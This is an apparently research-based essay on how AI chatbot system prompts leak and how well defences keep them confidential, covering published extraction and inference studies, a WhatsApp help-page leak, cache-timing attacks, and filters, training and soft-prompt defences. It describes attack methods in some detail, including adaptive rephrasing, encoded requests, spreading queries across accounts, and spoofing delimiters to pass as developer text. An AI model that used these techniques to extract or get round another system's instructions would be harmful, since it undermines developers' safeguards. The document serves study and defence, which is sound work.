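Most people who read a leaked prompt don't have to extract it themselves. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe public GitHub collections of prompts, including tool descriptions, from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. The collections have over 137,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. One of the collections is by Johnson, the Icelandic hobbyist whose copies *The Washington Post* drew attention to in 2026.

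For the companies concerned, the argument about leak rates is largely over, because one success was enough.

A text in one of these collections may not be genuine. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, a Reddit user posted what he said was its verbatim system prompt. The same text had appeared on GitHub a day earlier. According to Digital Trends' *‘You are ChatGPT’*, readers of the forum Hacker News questioned whether it was authentic and whether anyone could reproduce it, and some suggested it might be a decoy. OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company had described GPT-5 as a system that directs questions to different models, so it might have had more than one system prompt.

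The supposed 2025 prompt banned stock offers of further help such as "Would you like me to", and Johnson's later copy of ChatGPT's prompt had a similar rule against "If you want". This similarity makes the 2025 text more likely to have been genuine, at least in part, but someone could also have invented the rule after noticing that ChatGPT overused such phrases.

The GPT-5 text's appearance on both GitHub and Reddit is little evidence that it is genuine, because the Reddit user could have copied it from GitHub. Liu and von Hagen's matching versions of Bing's prompt were better evidence because they used different methods to get them, though von Hagen could have seen Liu's text. As leaked prompts spread, they become harder to confirm independently, because a chatbot may be repeating text it found on the web or was trained on.

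Readers can also check a leaked text against the chatbot's behaviour, as Willison did with the birthday banner in Anthropic's published prompt, but they could still miss a few invented lines in an otherwise real prompt.

### What would settle the matter

Zheng and colleagues tested a few real products but give no leak rate for them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues had a clear criterion for success but used a very artificial prompt. A better study would put known prompts of realistic length into complete applications, with their usual filters and usage limits. It would repeat each kind of request many times on each model and report the chance of success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

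Showing that a prompt is safe from extraction would take many attempts. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred failed attempts are compatible with a leak rate of nearly 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Some of the attempts should come from skilled people who can adapt, because testing with a fixed list of requests will underestimate what they can extract.

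The study should also include some applications with a blank system prompt. If the scoring method counted any extractions from these as successful, the researchers would know it was counting prompts the model had made up.

A single similarity score would not be enough, because different leaks do different kinds of harm. Li and colleagues use a better method. They measure a copy's functionality and adversarial utility, and count how many of the original prompt's keywords for identity, subject, terminology and restrictions the attacker recovered. For the shop, the researchers could record whether the attacker learned the $50 threshold.

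Developers could run most of this study on their own products more easily than outsiders could, because they have the true prompts and can lift the limits on repeated questions. An outside auditor should check the results, because a company that sells confidentiality has an interest in reporting a low extraction rate.

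## How prompts are exposed without the model reciting them

A system prompt can leak even if the model refuses every request for it. Users can work out instructions from the model's ordinary answers or find the text in the software around the model. Sometimes they can also learn about the prompt from how quickly the provider's servers respond.

### Working backwards from probabilities

Before a language model picks its next token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues asked whether someone who saw only those probabilities could reconstruct the preceding text. They first took 100 Wikipedia passages and replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym. The next-token probabilities still differed slightly dozens of tokens later, mostly for very unlikely tokens. A reader would be unlikely to notice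 these differences in the model's output, but another model can learn to use them to infer the earlier text.

A language model uses a prompt to calculate a list of probabilities for the next token. The researchers trained a second model to do the reverse and estimate the probability of each possible prompt from that list. Its training data was drawn from a collection of 2.33 million instructions, each paired with the probabilities that Meta's Llama-2 7B produced for it. Each list has 32,000 numbers, so they split it into 42 pieces that a small pretrained text model could process like the words in a sentence.

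The second model reconstructed 26.6% of unseen prompts word for word. On the chat version of Llama-2 the figure was 23.4%, while 20 different ways of asking for the prompt produced no exact copies. Incorrect reconstructions often kept the prompt's form but got details wrong. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. The prompts were short, at most 64 tokens.

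Few services show users all the probabilities, but some let programmers add a bonus to a chosen token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the model's first choice equals the gap between its original score and the top score. An attacker can find that bonus by halving the range of possible values with each call, but has to repeat the search for each of the model's 32,000 tokens. At 16 calls per token, reconstructing one prompt would take 512,000 calls, which a provider ought to notice.

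Morris and colleagues thought a provider that lets people generate text could be certain of protecting its prompt only if it returned nothing but text and made the model always choose its most likely token. Two of these researchers soon helped show that text alone can be enough to recover a prompt.

### Working backwards from ordinary replies

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) developed output2prompt, a method in which the attacker doesn't need the model's output probabilities and never asks about the prompt. Their research led Willison to compare system prompts with the code in a browser.

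To create training data, the researchers collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 real custom GPTs and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They then gave GPT-3.5 each prompt and made four requests that a curious customer might make, such as asking what the assistant does and when it would be useful. This produced 64 short answers per prompt. They trained a small model to reconstruct each prompt from its 64 answers. The model processes each answer separately before combining them, which cuts the largest memory requirement by a factor of 64. Training took four hours on one graphics processor.

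On 1,000 prompts that the model had not seen, the reconstructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.98 to the originals. GPT-4o judged that 99% of the pairs would probably produce similar outputs. The wording matched much less closely, scoring 36.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share.

Those figures overstate how well the method works, because GPT-3.5 had written all the prompts in the same way. The researchers also tested it on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store. Similarity fell to 0.90, BLEU fell to 6.4, and the share of reconstructed prompts that GPT-4o rated as likely to behave like the originals fell to 65.5%. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone could often make a usable imitation of a simple custom GPT without recovering the text of its prompt, which would almost never happen.

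Some sellers don't let strangers question the model. Prompt marketplaces, where a good prompt can cost $20, may show only one example of an input and its output. In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to copy prompts from that one example.

The method first identifies common errors in guessed prompts. For each of 18 categories, such as emails or travel advice, a language model guesses the prompts behind public examples, runs its guesses and compares the results with the originals. If its guesses at email prompts often get the tone wrong, the method gives tone more weight when it attacks an email prompt that is for sale. It then removes details specific to the example. If a listing shows an advertisement for a mobile phone, the first guess will probably mention phones, and replacing that word with a blank makes the copied prompt work for other products.

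Yang and colleagues also attacked 50 popular custom GPTs whose makers claimed to have included protective instructions. With a single query, their method succeeded on up to 48%, compared with 8% for prompt injection. An attack succeeded if the copy's outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure. The 8% is far below the 77.5% that Wei reports for defended custom GPTs, so the injection attacks in this comparison may have been weak.

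### Long prompts and agents that show only actions

Both methods date from 2024, when researchers mostly tested them on short prompts. Li and colleagues assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity to test how well extraction works on the kind of prompts companies use now.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A persona | 100 |
| 2 | A persona, with either formatting rules or tools | 250 |
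| 3 | A persona, formatting rules, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | The contents of level 3, with defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Prompts from real commercial services | 4,000 or more |

Simple direct requests for the prompt gradually became less accurate on all five measures as the prompts became more complex. In another test, accuracy fell when the application showed only the model's final answer and hid its reasoning and tool calls.

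They then ran the inference methods on all 150 prompts, with GPT-4o as the target, and measured the share of the prompts' keywords that each recovered. Output2prompt recovered 0.3% and PRSA 4.8%. T-GPS, a later method that repeatedly revises a draft prompt, recovered 10.4%. Their own method, ExtraHerO, recovered 30.9%, but it is closer to asking the model about its prompt than to inferring it. It works through a template of the parts that system prompts usually have and adapts its questions to the replies.

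One of the 150 prompts instructed a warehouse's inventory bot to forecast demand when fewer than ten units were left, and to reorder if demand looked high. ExtraHerO recovered this rule, but PRSA produced an instruction to write four sections of numbered points about the bot's abilities, apparently because it treated the layout of the bot's answers as the bot's instructions.

Prompts were even harder to recover from agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer, because an outsider sees mostly clicks and other actions. PRSA recovered no keywords from any of the six agents that Li and colleagues tested, and Output2prompt recovered a few from only one. ExtraHerO, a method designed for agents, still did badly on some of them. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent.

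These results are good evidence that the 2024 methods, unmodified, don't work on modern prompts, but weaker evidence that prompts can't be inferred from a model's outputs. Output2prompt had learned to write prompts of about 200 tokens, so it could hardly have reproduced one of 4,000, and an attacker could train a new version on long prompts. But more training won't help if the outputs don't contain enough information about the prompt. For example, an agent might click the same button under many different instructions.

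### A hidden discount in seven questions

An attacker who wants only one rule doesn't have to reconstruct the prompt around it. Suppose a shop's sales chatbot may give discounts up to a secret ceiling, which is a whole number between 1% and 100%. The chatbot agrees to any discount within the ceiling and refuses anything higher. If the ceiling is 18%, a customer can find it like this:

| Discount requested | Answer | Range left for the ceiling |
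|---|---|---|
| 51% | No | 1–50% |
| 26% | No | 1–25% |
| 13% | Yes | 13–25% |
| 19% | No | 13–18% |
| 16% | Yes | 16–18% |
| 17% | Yes | 17–18% |
| 18% | Yes | 18% |

Seven questions are enough to identify one of 100 possible ceilings because 2⁷ is 128. The length of the rest of the prompt, whether 100 tokens or 4,000, makes no difference.

Some developers protect a prompt with a filter that scans the chatbot's replies for passages from it. That can catch a model reciting its instructions, but here the replies are only "yes" and "no", so they contain no passage to catch. Blocking the number 18 wouldn't help either, because the customer supplies the numbers. To prevent the leak, the filter would have to block the chatbot's decisions, which would stop it from selling anything.

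Making the chatbot less predictable would slow the customer down but probably wouldn't stop him. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. The customer can ask each question five times and go with the majority, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time. He would then need 35 questions instead of seven and would have about a 94% chance of finding the exact ceiling. The shop would also refuse some discounts it wanted to give and grant some it didn't.

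Limiting each customer to one or two offers would work better, as long as people can't easily open new accounts. The shop could also make an accepted offer binding, so that nobody could collect answers without risking a commitment. Neither measure depends on hiding the prompt's wording.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues added an instruction telling the model not to reveal its prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, but the scores for output2prompt and PRSA rose slightly. Those two scores were so low to begin with that the rise means little, though the lack of a drop is what one would expect of methods that don't rely on the model disobeying.

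### What answers don't reveal

The customer in the example learns the ceiling but not the sentence that sets it. He also can't tell whether it applies to everyone. The prompt might allow 30% for people who threaten to cancel a subscription, and he won't discover that unless he does so himself.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a similar case. A prompt tells the model to act as a historian until the user enters a keyword, and from then on as a futuristic technologist. Someone who doesn't know the keyword would see only the historian, so output2prompt would reconstruct only that half of the prompt. They also warn that the method may not recover exact text, such as worked examples included for the model to imitate.

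Inference is almost useless for stealing credentials. A random password doesn't affect how a chatbot describes itself or answers questions about parcels, so the answers contain no trace of the password. None of these methods would have found the code that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted. Inference most easily exposes whatever affects ordinary answers most, such as the persona, the format and the commercial rules.

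### Prompts in the files users receive

Some companies include the prompt in the program they send to users. For example, programmers can install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages, and people have recovered prompts from the program's files. Zheng and colleagues used one of these recovered copies to check one of their extractions.

Developers often compress such code and replace meaningful names with single letters, which makes it tedious to read. They have to leave the prompt in ordinary language for the model to follow it, so it stands out as a block of plain English in the surrounding code. Encrypting the prompt would help only a little, because a user who controls the computer can inspect the text once the program has decrypted it.

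A company can avoid this by keeping the prompt on its own server. The program on the user's computer then sends only the user's message, and the server adds the instructions. But the company must also make sure the server doesn't send the prompt back. Open WebUI sent administrators' prompts to ordinary users, and Grok's website exposed the instructions for its personas.

### WhatsApp's help pages

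In October 2026, it emerged that WhatsApp had mistakenly published instructions for its support chatbot in the code of its help pages. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) attributes the story to the magazine *Wired*. Redact, an American company that makes tools for deleting personal data, had examined 545 pages and found 102 blocks of instructions on 80 of them, according to Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions*.

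Visitors to the help page saw only the ordinary article, but anyone who opened the page's source could also read blocks of text that the browser didn't display. The blocks were labeled "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which suggests that the chatbot received them together with the article. If so, they were hidden instructions of the kind that OWASP's 2026 category covers, though not necessarily part of the chatbot's system prompt.

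Most of the instructions were unremarkable, and at least one protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest that a child give a false age. Two were more controversial. On the account deletion page, the chatbot was told not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. On the page about reporting and blocking people, it was told not to refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR when users mentioned lawyers or lawsuits, even if the user had brought those laws up. Clubic points out that WhatsApp's own European privacy policy states that users can complain to the Irish regulator.

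WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, blamed a technical error. He said the text was meant for the chatbot and that the company wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. That is a reasonable aim, but telling somebody that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* notes that the discovery revealed the rules but no actual conversations, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot withheld this information.

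According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), journalists found the same instructions in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had removed the instructions from the live site by 18 October. They remained public in the Internet Archive's copy, and TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, istruzioni nascoste per l'AI* explains how readers can find them there.

This kind of leak is better evidence than an extraction, because the instructions came from WhatsApp's own site, independent copies exist, and the company confirmed what they were for. Without the error, a user would have had great difficulty finding out why the chatbot never mentioned regulators. Even if she had noticed the omission, it could have meant either that the chatbot lacked the information or that it had been instructed to leave it out.

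The error may also have affected other companies' chatbots. If someone asked a chatbot with web search how to delete a WhatsApp account, it might have read the page's source and found an instruction not to mention regulators. That would have been an unintended indirect prompt injection. Infobae reports that Breckman did not say whether other chatbots had read the text, or how long it had been there.

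### Timing a shared cache

A chatbot's model has to process the same system prompt with every message. A provider can save the results in a cache and reuse them whenever a new input begins with the same text. This saves money and makes the answer start sooner.

The time saved can reveal information about another customer's prompt if several customers share the cache. Suppose an attacker opens his own account with the provider a bank uses. He sends an input that begins with his guess at the bank's prompt and measures how long the answer takes to start. If it starts unusually quickly, someone has probably sent that text recently. This gives him evidence about the bank's prompt without using its chatbot.

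It would be hard for an attacker to discover an unknown prompt from cache timing. The cache matches text only from the beginning, so a wrong word near the start prevents any later text from matching. Systems may also store the results in blocks of many tokens, in which case the attacker must get a whole block right before the timing changes. Network delays add noise, so the attacker would have to repeat each measurement, and the repeats need care because the earlier attempts may now be in the cache.

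Timing is more promising for checking whether a prompt posted online is genuine. A fast response to the exact text would be evidence that someone is using it, although that person might only be another reader testing the same copy.

Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, so that the attacker's guesses never match anything stored for the bank. This should add little to the provider's computing costs, because two companies' prompts rarely begin with the same long passage. A developer who wants to keep her prompt secret should check that her provider, and any other company that passes her requests to the model, keeps customers' caches separate.

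### What better training would change

Better training would mostly help against requests to recite the prompt. It could also teach a model to avoid answering some questions that make the prompt easy to infer, such as a long series about hypothetical discounts. But a model that follows its instructions can't hide their effect on its answers.

In one respect, better training makes a prompt easier to infer. A customer can find the 18% discount limit in seven questions if the model applies it correctly every time, but he has to repeat questions if the model follows its instructions erratically, because its answers are unreliable.

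Training has no effect on the other routes, because the model takes no part in them. A model that never recited its prompt would not have kept the instructions out of WhatsApp's help pages or Claude Code's files, and it can't stop a provider from sharing a cache or an employee with access from copying the prompt. Developers have to protect the prompt as they would any other confidential file, by controlling where it is stored, who can open it and what their servers send out.

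## How well technical defences keep a prompt confidential

Access controls can protect the stored copies of a prompt. The copy in the model's input is harder to protect, because the model has to read it to follow it. Defences for that copy try to stop the model from repeating it, or to intercept any reply that does. None of these defences hides the prompt's effect on ordinary answers, so a customer could still find the shop's 18% discount ceiling in seven questions.

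### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions confidential. Zheng and colleagues tested one on four leading models, using prompts the researchers knew. They also tested a much longer instruction that described the techniques JustAsk uses and explained how to recognise and answer each one. The table shows how closely the text JustAsk recovered matched the real prompt.

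| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced similarity by 6% on average and didn't help Claude at all. The longer one reduced it by 18%, which is probably close to the best it could do, because it described the techniques JustAsk then used, and JustAsk can only choose from a fixed set. But a developer has to guess what attackers will try. She also has to send the long description with every message, and Anthropic warns that leak-resistant wording can make a model worse at the rest of its task.

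Li and colleagues got a better result, by one measure, from a short instruction on GPT-4o. It greatly reduced the share of keywords that ExtraHerO recovered, but the similarity in meaning between the copy and the original fell only from 81.4 to 72.6 out of 100. The attacker still learned roughly what the prompt was about but missed most of the specific terms, such as the names of tools and rules.

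Two features of that experiment favour the defence. Li and colleagues say that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get past a defence. They also ended an attack and counted it as a failure if the service recognised and refused it, whereas a real attacker would try again.

Evidence from real applications is less encouraging. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They judged that 1,064 had leaked their prompts, and about 52% of those prompts included an instruction against disclosure. They don't say how many of the other 136 applications had such an instruction, but even if all of them did, about 80% of the applications with one leaked their prompts.

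### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attack

A model can refuse every direct request for its prompt and still reveal it when someone words the request differently. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details for *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They kept the 46 that all seven of their models consistently protected from direct questions. When they asked for the same instructions in an encoded or structured form, requests for some types of structured data succeeded more than 90% of the time.

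The experiment counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak and included older and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, so the newest models might do much better. It still shows how misleading a test can be, because a developer who tried only direct requests would have measured a leak rate of zero.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. A filter that blocks every message containing the words "system prompt" will get a perfect score if all the test messages contain those words, but an attacker who knows about the filter will leave them out. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to the defence as well as to the prompt, and a fair test has to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

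An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to get around it. The attacker can ask for a paraphrase if a filter checks for the prompt's exact wording, or spread questions across several accounts if a monitor checks for repeated questions from one user. The attacker can also learn from each refusal and revise the next request. Until somebody has tried such attacks, a developer can conclude little from a low leak rate against a fixed list.

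Sahu and colleagues also had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompts as a defence. They found that small changes in wording and structure could greatly reduce leakage without retraining the target model, though less so for Llama 3 8B. This takes little enough effort to be worth trying. But they found that adding a single word to a request could substantially change how often it succeeded, so an attacker might get around the new wording by rephrasing the request.

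### Training the model to obey

Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to make a model follow an instruction not to disclose its prompt, even when users press it to. Guo and colleagues found that this training made GPT-5-Mini much more robust against human testers who adapted their attacks.

They also tested how well the model keeps secrets. In a test based on Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break each other's defences, training raised robustness from 76% to 91% when the rule was in the developer's message and from 86% to 94% when it was in the system message. In another test, the model acted as a tutor whose prompt contained the answer to a maths problem, and it was allowed to give hints but not the answer. It succeeded at least 96% of the time before training and 99% of the time afterwards.

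Many of these secrets are short, such as a PIN, a password or one answer. A program can easily check whether a reply contains a four-digit PIN. It is much harder to define when a shop's chatbot has revealed a 4,000-token prompt, because the chatbot has to tell customers about the refund policy that the prompt contains. So the results are better evidence about protecting a password than about protecting a set of business rules.

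Hierarchy training also needs a confidentiality instruction to enforce. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats unauthorised prompt extraction as a failure of the hierarchy when it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Without a confidentiality instruction ranked above the user, the model can recite its prompt without breaking the hierarchy. A developer who wants secrecy should still write that instruction, even though it does little on its own.

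This training makes the model slightly worse for ordinary users. Scores on science and maths tests barely changed, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. False refusals became less common in the researchers' own test, where correct answers to harmless requests rose from 79% to 100%, but that test resembled the training data. On harmless requests based on Tensor Trust, the score fell from 91% to 90%.

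*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026) calls the boundary between system and user instructions brittle in proprietary models, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025. The October 2026 results of Zoppi Serpa and colleagues are more favourable to the defence, because several of the newest commercial models never revealed the planted code. Outsiders can't tell how much of this resistance comes from training and how much from filters the companies may have added, but no other defence has such good results on current commercial models.

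### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A developer can also use software outside the model to look for leaks. A simple method is to add a canary string to the prompt, which is a random code used only for this purpose. If the code appears in a reply, the application blocks the reply and alerts her. False alarms are extremely rare because a model is very unlikely to produce the same 16 random characters by chance.

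A canary can catch some indirect leaks too. A filter looking for the code that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted would have blocked the French translations that revealed it. But it would miss a summary, an encoded copy or an extract from another part of the prompt. If the application displays replies word by word, the user may have read a good deal of the leaked text before the code appears. Holding each reply until the check is complete avoids this, but makes the user wait.

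Filters that compare a reply with the whole prompt can also catch extracts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested one against two programs that revise their requests after each reply. Without a defence, these programs recovered an unbroken copy of the prompt in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The filter reduced this to between 9% and 33%, but the recovered text was often still similar in meaning to the original.

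PromptKeeper looks for leaks by testing how likely the model would be to produce a given reply. If the result suggests that the reply reveals the prompt, PromptKeeper has the model answer again with a dummy prompt. An ordinary user who triggers a false alarm therefore gets an answer written without the developer's instructions.

Researchers disagree about how well PromptKeeper works. In the same tests as the filter, it reduced unbroken copies to 3% or less. Yang and colleagues found that it still leaked a good deal on three other small models and gave poor answers to ordinary questions. They used different attacks, and their ordinary questions were open-ended, so harmless answers varied more and were harder to tell from leaks. The more favourable comparison reported only leakage, so it couldn't show whether answer quality suffered.

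*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes AdvGuard, a defence that examines users' messages before they reach the model. A classifier gives each message a risk score and blocks the most suspicious ones. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster of linked messages. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a neural network classifies each as a likely attack or as harmless repetition, such as a user revising an essay.

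In tests where one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks. Against the two adaptive programs, it kept the rate of unbroken copies of the prompt between 1% and 9%. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message, which a user would hardly notice. These results come from GPT-2, released in 2019, and small open models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. The detection rates may carry over to a commercial chatbot because AdvGuard doesn't inspect the model, but the leak rates may be different there.

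AdvGuard analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 messages, but most of the successful extractions by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took a single message. For short attacks, AdvGuard relies entirely on its first classifier, which caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but only 69% in another. The two programs adapted to AdvGuard's refusals but did not use knowledge of how it works, and the researchers excluded attackers who use several accounts. They argue correctly that spreading out an attack makes it slower and more expensive, but this doesn't show that the attack would fail.

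False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, because real users seldom try to extract a prompt. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages. If a chatbot received a million messages a day, of which 100 were extraction attempts, AdvGuard would at that 3.4% rate wrongly flag about 34,000 messages and catch at most 100 attacks. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. Some would do more harm than a single refusal, because when AdvGuard flags a cluster, it also blocks the user's later messages in that session.

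### Replacing the prompt with something unreadable

ProxyPrompt replaces the original prompt with a substitute that is meant to have the same effect. The model doesn't have the original text, so an attacker who extracts its prompt gets the substitute.

Prompt obfuscation can also replace the prompt's words with numbers. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Instead of writing words for the model to convert, developers can have a computer search directly for numbers that make the model behave as the original prompt would. These "soft prompts" don't correspond to any readable text. SysVec, short for system vectors, instead inserts numbers into the model's intermediate layers.

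Yang and colleagues compared these methods on LeakBench, a test set they built from 50 prompts of the kind real applications use. It includes 200 extraction attempts for each of three small open models and about 5,000 ordinary questions. Another language model scores how much of the prompt each reply to an attack reveals, from 1 to 10, and how good each reply to an ordinary question is, on the same scale. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

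| Defence | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Similarity to the prompt (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 |

Models using obfuscation or SysVec revealed almost nothing about their prompts, but their answers were much worse. Both methods replace the prompt with a substitute that learns to imitate it from a limited number of example questions and answers. If a shop's prompt has a special rule for damaged gift cards but no example mentions gift cards, the substitute may not include the rule, and the developer can't check by reading it.

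In a further test with three more realistic applications, obfuscation worked acceptably for one that mainly had to maintain a persona but badly for one with many detailed rules. It is therefore least reliable for detailed prompts, which companies would most want to protect.

Most developers couldn't use the vector methods themselves, because an ordinary text API doesn't let them insert numbers into the model's layers. The company that runs the model would have to provide the defence.

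### AREA and its adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues developed AREA, the last defence in the table, after studying why models ignore instructions against disclosure. As a model writes, its attention mechanism determines how much weight each earlier token gets. When an attack succeeded, the model tended to give less weight to the defensive instruction and more to the attacker's message, often from the first word of its reply. This is a correlation, so the shift in attention might not be what caused the model to comply with the attacker.

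AREA keeps the readable prompt and adds two things after it: an instruction with a fixed refusal phrase, and a short soft prompt *s*. Training leaves the model unchanged and looks for the *s* that minimises:

L(s) = λₜLₜ(s) + λᵦLᵦ(s) + λᵤLᵤ(s)

Lₜ falls as the model attends more to the defensive instruction relative to the user's message. Lᵦ falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an attack with the refusal phrase. Lᵤ measures how much the defence changes the model's answers to ordinary questions. The three λ values weight these terms, so increasing λᵤ better preserves ordinary answers but somewhat weakens secrecy.

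On LeakBench, AREA leaked far less than a model with only an instruction, and its answers were almost as good. Its advantage also held on larger open models, up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers designed both the defence and the test, so they had an interest in that result, but they also attacked AREA harder than many inventors would.

The first attacks targeted the defence's mechanism. Some were written to compete with the defensive instruction for attention, some to distract the model with a long harmless passage, some to obtain encoded output, and some to get around the refusal phrase. Average leakage scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence.

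The researchers then had a language model revise its attacks over many rounds. When this model could see only the chatbot's replies, leakage rose slightly. In the harshest test, the researchers used the true prompt to pick out the best of the model's attempts. After 90 rounds the similarity reached about 0.67, roughly the same as on LeakBench when an instruction was the only defence. Most of the leaked text paraphrased the prompt. Changing λᵤ restored some of the protection.

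Yang and colleagues call this result an upper bound because a real attacker doesn't have the true prompt to compare with. But a real attacker may be able to come close to it. The revealing replies were already among those he had received, so he only needed a way to recognise them, such as a model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained to spot genuine extractions. The result is also not a strict upper bound, because a more skilful attacker might have produced better attempts to choose from.

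AREA takes about nine minutes to train on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for obfuscation and SysVec. The training is short, but it has to be repeated for each new system prompt. A company that wants to correct its chatbot's behaviour at once would have to wait for the training or run the new prompt undefended until it finishes.

### The price of exact text

These defences mostly make the exact text of a prompt harder to obtain, and do much less to hide its meaning. The instruction on GPT-4o reduced the keywords that ExtraHerO could recover by about 70% but the similarity by only 11%, and the adaptive attack on AREA produced mostly paraphrases. The defences are therefore more useful to a company that wants to prevent word-for-word copying than to a shop with a secret refund threshold, which a paraphrase can reveal as well as the exact text.

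Combining defences helps if they fail against different attacks. Suppose a model leaks its prompt in 1% of attempts and a filter misses 10% of leaks. If those failures were unrelated, only 0.1% of attempts would succeed. But an attacker who knows about the filter can ask only for paraphrases, which the filter nearly always misses. The attacker's success rate would then be much closer to the model's leak rate without a filter.

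The best reason to doubt this judgement is how well the newest models resist extraction. If they protect a long set of business rules as well as they protected a 16-character code, their prompts could be much more confidential than most published results suggest.

To find out, researchers could put 50 specific facts, such as thresholds and exceptions, into the prompt of a complete application running on one of these models. They would give skilled attackers full details of the defence but not the facts, allow them thousands of attempts and pay them for each fact they recovered. A second group would try to infer the facts by reading only ordinary customers' conversations with the same application.

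If the attackers recovered no more facts than the second group did, the defence would be hiding everything that ordinary use doesn't reveal. The researchers would also have to measure false refusals, delays and answer quality for ordinary customers, because a chatbot that refused every question would keep all 50 facts secret.

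## Does reading the prompt help an attacker?

Hiding a prompt protects an application only if reading it would help an attacker do more. A password in the prompt clearly meets that condition. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that a leaked prompt isn't necessarily harmful in itself, because its value to an attacker lies in the privileged information it contains. The value of rules, tool descriptions and formatting is harder to judge.

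### What an attacker could learn

The prompt might reveal an exception to a rule. Suppose a shop's chatbot asks for a photograph of damaged goods unless the customer says the parcel arrived wet. A dishonest customer who has read that clause knows they can avoid sending a photograph by claiming the parcel was wet.

The prompt might also show how the application separates customers' messages from the developer's text. If it puts a row of asterisks around each customer's message, an attacker can type his own row of asterisks and follow it with text that looks like the developer's. Tool descriptions would let him ask for a particular function by name. And if the prompt tells the model to ignore orders it finds in web pages, he can word his attack so that it doesn't look like one.

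An attacker can guess some of this without the prompt. Many people would try blaming the rain, and an agent that operates a phone can presumably tap and swipe. The useful comparison is therefore between an attacker who has read the prompt and one who makes sensible guesses without it.

### A large gain with a missing control

Li and colleagues tested whether extracted prompts helped with a later attack. They define adversarial utility as

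U(θ′) = ASR(θ′) − ASR(none)

where θ′ is the extracted prompt and ASR is the attack success rate. If an attack works 20% of the time without the prompt and 50% of the time with it, the adversarial utility is 30 percentage points.

In their chatbot test, the attacker tried to make GPT-4o output a fixed, harmless sentence instead of doing its job. They used the same 150 system prompts as in their extraction tests and gave the attacker whatever each of six extraction methods had recovered.

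| Source of the attacker's text | Keywords recovered | Attack success rate | Adversarial utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| Asking the model to continue a supposed opening | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
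| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

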